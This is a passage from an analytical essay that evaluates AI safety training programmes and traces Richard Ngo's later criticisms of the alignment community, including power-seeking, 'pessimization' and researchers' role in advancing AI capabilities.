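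None of these figures has a comparison group. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field, looked at 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She estimates that funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes. BlueDot does not define an "impactful role" or say how many graduates its 25% is based on.

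Without a comparison, a programme can't tell how much of its alumni's success comes from the training and how much from choosing people who would have succeeded anyway. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants. If it had chosen the same 120 people and taught them nothing, many would probably still be working in AI safety a few years later. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen are likely to enter the field without the programme. At ARENA, which had about 570 applicants, all six people with jobs lined up had received their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted from attending, which is better evidence for the course.

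In Ngo's terms, the best-known training programmes do a lot of recruiting. The 2022 version of AI Safety Fundamentals, then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, is a fairer test of teaching, because it accepted 342 of its 450 applicants. Of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety by early 2024, 85 already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The organisers believed that most of the other 20 would not be working in it without the course. The course cost about £1,400 per person if it gets credit for all 105, and about £7,500 if it gets credit only for the 20. Even the higher figure is cheap if the organisers are right about the 20, but they judged this from application forms and a survey. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that people take such courses because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

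Most programmes score their applicants, and those who just miss the cut-off are usually about as promising as those who just clear it. Thomas-Walters suggests following both groups and counting how many work full-time in AI safety eighteen months later.

Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, and 60% of those who scored 70 to 72 end up in the field. If 45% of rejected applicants who scored 67 to 69 also end up in the field, the programme has raised the chances of people near the cut-off by about 15 percentage points. If 60% of those rejected applicants do, the programme has made no difference to people near the cut-off, though it could advertise the same success rate in both cases.

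The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. With 40 people on each side, the margin of error on that 15-point gap would be about 22 points. A study would need about 170 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The method also provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who are far above the cut-off and may account for most of the good done. Thomas-Walters answers that these are the people most likely to have succeeded without help. That seems plausible for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation, where meeting the right mentor or co-founder might matter a great deal.

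Ryan Kidd of MATS resisted another reader's suggestion that programmes choose among good applicants by lottery. He said that top mentors volunteer their time and want only the best fellows, and that AI may match human abilities in just a few years. He asked whether there was some equivalent of a covid challenge trial that would suit the emergency. Thomas-Walters replied that his argument favoured her proposal to look back at old scores, since this would not make any cohort worse. She is right, and it is hard to see why a community that prizes evidence hasn't looked at the scores.

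Even a good study of applicants would not show whether graduates took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, which would benefit the graduates but not the field. In the MATS survey, 32 alumni said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had given them a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a better CV may only help one candidate beat another. Still, as Thomas-Walters accepts, a programme that screens applicants well saves employers time.

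The shortage may be of senior people rather than junior ones. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, but thought the field was short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising people out, and that AI automation was raising hiring standards further. Ngo's forecast that teaching would become more important may still be correct, but the people who most need it could be future managers rather than undergraduates. None of these programmes report on the courage and integrity that Ngo was emphasising by 2026.

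### Where trained people go

In April 2026 an AI safety researcher argued that Anthropic clearly had a majority of the field's "skill-weighted" talent, which counts an excellent researcher for more than a beginner. The researcher estimated that two years earlier Anthropic had more than any other organisation but less than half. This is an informed impression rather than a count. The researcher also wrote that the AI safety community no longer really existed independently of Anthropic, which one reader called an exaggeration. Another wondered if the point was that only Anthropic and its close partners can still influence events, and thought this false for policy work but plausible for technical research. A commenter also pointed out that outsiders doing technical work are at a disadvantage because most of the interesting behaviours don't appear in small models.

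The big AI companies have always been interested in the programmes' graduates. After ARENA's second course in 2023, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked about promising participants, which McDougall and O'Rourke took as a good sign. The skills transfer easily to other machine-learning work, and Shlegeris thought the best curriculum for that work would be "not that different" from MLAB's. ARENA tries to select people who will work on safety rather than on AI development in general.

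Few fellowship alumni seem to have switched from making AI safer to making it more capable. In a rough count of alumni from nine fellowships, about 30, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies but outside the safety teams. One defender of MATS argued that even a much higher share would be acceptable. In their example, 10,000 people are making AI more capable and 1,000 are making it safer. If a programme added 500 to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that the ratio matters more than how fast AI advances. It also counts a safety researcher at Anthropic the same as one anywhere else.

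That difference matters for Ngo's original purpose. He wanted EA to become a group that could respond to a crisis when existing institutions could not, and a company's employees cannot freely redirect themselves when they disagree with its plans. Anthropic may well be faster than a government, but it has investors and customers to answer to, and even Britain, which was fast with its vaccines, used them for its own citizens first. The researcher who made the claim did not think the concentration was clearly bad, because a leading company that cares about safety might be able to use slower, safer methods. It would be bad if Anthropic were wrong about an important question, if profit or status distorted its thinking, or if it could not make good use of the extra people. Much of the movement's future money may come from the same company, which would leave fewer people in a position to notice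 such a mistake and act on it.

More training would serve Ngo's purpose better if more graduates built something of their own. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at one of these, Apollo Research, has said it would not exist without MATS. That is only one person's judgement, but it is much more specific about what a programme changed than the share of alumni who found jobs.

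## How do Ngo's later criticisms compare with the essay?

None of Ngo's later pieces mentions *Three intuitions about EA*, so readers have to compare the texts directly. The essay was about all of EA, while the later pieces are mostly about the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI). Many of these people have links to EA, but a reader could accept everything Ngo says about them and still think well of EA's work on malaria.

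Ngo was at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, commented on the debate over pausing AI in September 2023, and published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* in July 2024. He left late that year, after OpenAI dissolved Miles Brundage's policy research team, because staying would have meant much less freedom in his research. By 2026 he was working independently, and his criticism had become much more pointed.

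### How responsibility looks from outside

In 2022 Ngo thought EA could take responsibility for the world because it could quickly gather talent, money and ideas. In 2024 he considered how the same activity looks to everyone else. He first claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. He doesn't use the term to imply anything about motives, and he grants that the actions may be right. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people who worry about AI for jobs and grants, and recruiting high school and college students. In 2022 he had discussed how to train such students but had not treated recruiting them as a bid for power.

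He thinks the community does more of this than most advocacy groups, partly because its members feel an unusual sense of urgency and responsibility. In the essay he argued that the community should aim for responsibility, but here he uses it to help explain why outsiders distrust the community.

His second claim is that the world defends itself against such behaviour. Outsiders can't check motives, so they look at who would gain power. Ngo thinks this habit is useful, because people often come up with good arguments after the fact for things that benefit them. He lists the backlash so far, including attacks on billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism and a movement for open-source AI. His third claim is that the stakes will rise. Once more people see that control over AI is an important kind of power, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in.

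Ngo suggests two remedies, legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy means doing work such as informing the public or designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. Competence matters because, as the risks become more obvious, it matters less whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more whether they can respond sensibly to a confusing situation. This emphasis on competence is a bigger change from the essay than the warning about power. After covid, Ngo thought that institutions full of competent people could not absorb a new idea in time. By 2024 he was counting on competent outsiders to change their minds as the evidence grew.

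He later added a third point, which he thought might matter most in practice. People who believe it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will try to control anyone unreasonable enough to spoil the plan. The targets of this control resist, which makes the planners more worried and more controlling. Ngo instead suggests making contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates. This is close to Hoffman's objection to universal responsibility, and it largely answers whether the community should advise or steer. A group that follows this rule can offer a government a forecast, but it can't make plans that depend on overruling the government.

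One objection is that Ngo was criticising the safety community while his own employer was pursuing far more power. He did write that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, and that he left them aside because people already expect it of them. That is a fair reason to choose a topic, but he mentions OpenAI in the post only to disclose that he worked there. His own later account also gives the objection some force. In 2026 he recalled that he had once strongly downvoted another researcher's post because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified at how sycophantic he had been.

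Another reader later scored the 2024 post at zero, while accepting its facts. This reader thought Ngo had badly underrated how hard it is to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States once voters care about it. The reader argued that under the current electoral system, more attention will bring more polarisation by default. If so, legitimacy can reduce suspicion of the community's motives without stopping the parties from taking sides. Legitimacy may still be worth having, since a polarised public would be even harsher towards a group that seemed to be grabbing power.

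### Scale when failure hurts other people

Ngo revised the second intuition more openly. In a talk at EA Global Boston in 2024, which he published the following March, he divided the history of EA and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they built organisations and looked for a few massive successes. The third began when their actions started to affect the world at large. His examples include the collapse of FTX and the launch of ChatGPT.

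Ngo says hits-based thinking suits the second wave but not the third. Like MacAskill, he contrasts a company, which can only go bust, with somebody who shapes AI regulation and may do enormous harm. Having a large effect is therefore no longer enough. The essay's discussion of the startup mindset left out this risk. Hits-based giving may still make sense in some areas, since a failed grant for vaccine research mostly wastes money.

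Ngo's main example of a movement that went wrong at scale is environmentalism. He said it had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and had obstructed clean energy through environmental reviews. He called the first claim somewhat controversial and asked the audience to take the whole list at about 80% strength. Even at that strength, the nuclear claim seems exaggerated. More reactors would have replaced some of the coal and gas burned for electricity, but people were burning fossil fuels long before reactors existed, and cars and ships would have kept using oil. Ngo also credited the movement with directing money to solar power. The more modest point, that a popular cause can seriously damage its own goal, does not depend on the exaggeration.

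Ngo thinks the community needs virtue ethics to operate at this scale, which means judging people by their character more than by their results or their obedience to rules. Companies face fairly clear legal and moral limits, but politics has few clear limits, so an unscrupulous person can do great harm without crossing one. He also said he would not want guilt-ridden people with a sense of "heroic responsibility" in charge of sensitive matters. In 2022 he had moved that responsibility from the individual to the community, but now he distrusted the feeling itself.

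It is uncertain whether virtues are harder to distort for convenience than calculations. A reader of *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, the first of Ngo's 2026 posts discussed here, pointed out that people can also choose convenient virtues or interpret them conveniently. For example, people who value honesty may disagree about whether it requires them to volunteer every important fact. Another reader answered that a community's virtues are hard to change once it has adopted them, while new evidence about consequences arrives constantly and gives people an excuse to change their minds. That stability is an advantage only if the community chose its virtues well at the start.

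In his later criticisms, Ngo kept the essay's interest in learning. He told the Boston audience that he planned to offer $2,000 to $5,000 for good write-ups of past mistakes. One of his questions was what EA had been missing about malaria vaccines, given that malaria was "kind of our big thing".

### Is pessimization more than failure?

Ngo later used the term "pessimization", which means producing the opposite of one's stated goal, for what he thinks happened to environmentalism. He describes three types. In direct pessimization, an enemy chooses actions because they will hurt you. In indirect pessimization, your own work helps other people bring about what you wanted to prevent. His example is early warnings about AI, which gave people few useful things to do and so inspired some of them to found AI companies. In perverse pessimization, a group sabotages its own cause, perhaps because its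 members would lose their status if the problem went away.

*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that activists often lose because they take on hard problems with powerful opponents. Sometimes they make one big mistake, or opportunists borrow their cause, as when people cite environmental concerns to block construction next door. The critic thinks Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes, when he should compare them with whatever would have replaced them. The critic rates the AI safety community well above average by that standard, because its likely replacement was a group of optimistic futurists who would hardly have noticed the danger.

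Ngo agreed that people could use the word to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult. He still thinks the failures have enough in common to deserve a name, and he hopes to describe the mechanisms precisely. He said that if he can't, that should count significantly against the concept. For now the critic has the stronger argument, because sabotage from within and a lost fight against an oil company need different remedies, and the shared name does not help anyone tell them apart.

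### How small arguments added up

Ngo applied the idea to his own field in August 2026, in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*. The alignment community had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Ngo argues that its members instead helped all three leading AI companies push capabilities forward, and justified it by reasoning about marginal impact.

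Much of his evidence concerns the origins of ChatGPT. At OpenAI, alignment researchers including Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A later project, WebGPT, taught a model to browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman arguing that this was alignment work because being able to look things up would make a model more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Another OpenAI researcher from that period replied that the honesty argument was obviously weak, and that they had told the people involved so at the time.

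Researchers disagree about how much the feedback method mattered. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred a model trained with feedback to a model over a hundred times larger trained only on examples. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Ngo at first thought this changed little, but later accepted that it might make the advantage much smaller.

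Similar things happened at DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and led its first serious push into large language models. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as alignment research, although the researchers had to create the assistant before they could align it. People at each company could tell themselves that someone else would do the work anyway, but that person was often another alignment researcher with the same excuse.

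A simple model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose AI progress depends on chips, data, algorithms and investment, and moves only as fast as the slowest of the four. If each grows by one unit a year, a team that doubles the growth of just one has no effect on progress. Four teams, each working on a different input, could all conclude that their own work makes no difference, but if they all go ahead, progress doubles. Real inputs can partly replace one another, so the effect would be less clear-cut, but the mistake resembles that of the hundred donors who each funded a small grant and never started the large project. In 2022 Ngo complained that marginal thinking keeps people from imagining big projects, but by 2026 he was more worried that it hides the harm people do together.

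Ngo makes this criticism of arguments about "overhang". If chips pile up while algorithms lag behind, a later discovery could suddenly run on all that hardware and produce a dangerous leap. Some researchers therefore argued for faster progress now, to use up the spare hardware. Ngo replies that people tended to pick whichever input they wanted to speed up and assume another would stay scarce. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making the overhang argument in 2022 or 2023, and was shocked to learn later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories.

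Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the best version of the overhang argument. One of its defenders answered that nobody had expected faster work to delay powerful AI. On this view, the dangerous stage would come sooner but pass more slowly, because there would be fewer chips in the world, and this would leave more time to study systems that were almost dangerous. Another reader thought events had undermined this argument, because AI may start to accelerate its own development just as spending on chips is growing fastest. Even Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and defends much of the past research, found the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect.

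### Ngo's rules and his verdict

Ngo compares many arguments about marginal impact to a promise to time a stock-market bubble. A fund manager says the market is overpriced, but offers to invest a client's money while it is still rising and sell before the crash. The client should be sceptical, because other investors have the same plan and every purchase inflates the bubble. Ngo does not trust himself to reason well about such cases, and prefers strategies that don't require him to.

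One of his rules is to act as if you were choosing for many more people than yourself. Others may copy you, and if you have more influence than you think, your mistakes will do more harm. Someone who followed this rule would be less likely to join a company they thought unethical to try to reduce its harm. In the model above, they would count the effect of speeding up all four inputs.

But the rule can also favour joining. One reader imagined everyone who worried about AI staying away from the companies for 15 years. In that scenario, other laboratories would still have made progress, though more slowly, and their leaders would never have warned about extinction. Safety advocates would have been complete outsiders when the critical moment came. The rule makes people consider the larger question of what everyone should do, but they still have to decide which of these worlds is better.

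Ngo also wants people to state the beliefs behind a big decision, and to say publicly when those beliefs change or prove false. If Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had publicly said that the company did not intend to advance capabilities, his employees and the wider community could have responded more easily when it began to do so. Ngo followed the spirit of this rule himself when he retracted a claim about Amodei. He had cited Amodei's paper on scaling laws, which showed how models improve with size, as evidence that Amodei would not hold back even research that greatly accelerated AI progress. He retracted this after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months.

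He concludes that alignment researchers, as a community, have "lost any moral right" to seek power for altruistic reasons, and that the same goes for plans that work backwards from some large effect on the world. In 2022 he had wanted a closely related community to become capable of steering humanity through crises. In the comments on the August post, he wrote that the alignment community had lost the ability to steer even itself. He thought nobody could turn the groups around Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, towards a strange and risky plan such as campaigning hard for a pause. One reader disagreed, saying that seven to eleven people there had enough influence. If Ngo is right, the community has lost the ability to respond quickly, which was its main qualification in the essay.

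Ngo has only partly reversed his views. He still believes that alignment researchers think about their impact more earnestly than any other community of similar size, and he doesn't object to such people gaining power if they are honest about it and have enough integrity. He is also very optimistic about what a small group of clear thinkers could achieve, though he now expects much less of the existing community.

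### Compared with what?

Several replies question whether the community did badly. One reader of the retrospective suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak, and that any warning about powerful AI would inspire some people to build it. On this view the result looks terrible, but there may have been no better option. Another reader thought the world might be better off with Anthropic in it, because the company worries about AI takeover and would probably support efforts to pause.

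Marks made the most careful case. He agreed that he was following much the same policy as Christiano, and that he should stop if it had made things worse, but he thought Ngo had treated the benefits as almost nothing. He noted that current AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Ngo answered that much had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck, and that a full comparison would require judging how history might otherwise have gone, which nobody can do reliably.

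Ngo says his main criticism is of the quality of the reasoning. He thinks people accepted arguments that suited them and hardly anyone was willing to say so. That criticism is easier to test than the total effect on the world. For example, he points out that Christiano's defence of his feedback research did not originally mention ChatGPT. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and is a severe critic of the AI companies, had praised a follow-up paper on learning from human feedback. When a reader mentioned this, Ngo said it moved him a little towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

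Ngo can't set the alternative histories aside entirely, because "pessimization" is a claim about them. As one reader noted, the word would normally mean that the community left alignment worse off than if it had done nothing. It is a much weaker claim that the community could have done more for alignment by avoiding capabilities work. By that weaker standard, EA has pessimized animal welfare by letting some of its members work on anything else. The charge of self-serving reasoning doesn't depend on the word "pessimization" and is stronger without it.

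### Who rewards integrity?

Jan Kulveit, who ran the covid forecasting project, has since worked with an alignment group in Prague. He wrote that in early 2023 the group saw several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and went on with other research. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ngo's example of integrity, became widely known because he joined OpenAI and then left in protest. Kulveit suspects that if Kokotajlo had been wiser and never joined, he would have struggled to get noticed.

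Ngo admitted that this applies to him too. He thinks the money and prestige he has from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends. He answered Kulveit that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they have to stay small. Giving that credit fairly is difficult, because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. One reader proposed publishing a coded fingerprint of each idea and revealing the idea once others had found it. Another replied that proving you had a good version of the idea might take a lot of writing and even experiments.

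Kulveit would rather change the incentives than ask people for repeated sacrifices. In his account, most people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless, so they don't knowingly trade safety for money. This account fits Ngo's diagnosis better than his remedy, since people whose beliefs have shifted will not feel that they lack integrity.

Another reader objected that better norms achieve little without political power. AI now attracts investment on the scale of a civilisation, and the reader thought even a flawed regulator would affect it more than a well-behaved group of researchers. Ngo takes politics seriously and admires the movement to pause AI for its courage, but he worries that politicians would subvert its demands. A law sold as a pause might in practice let only one party, or the president's favourite company, continue. His concern is reasonable, but it leaves open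 how a group small enough to keep its standards would get an honest version of the law passed.
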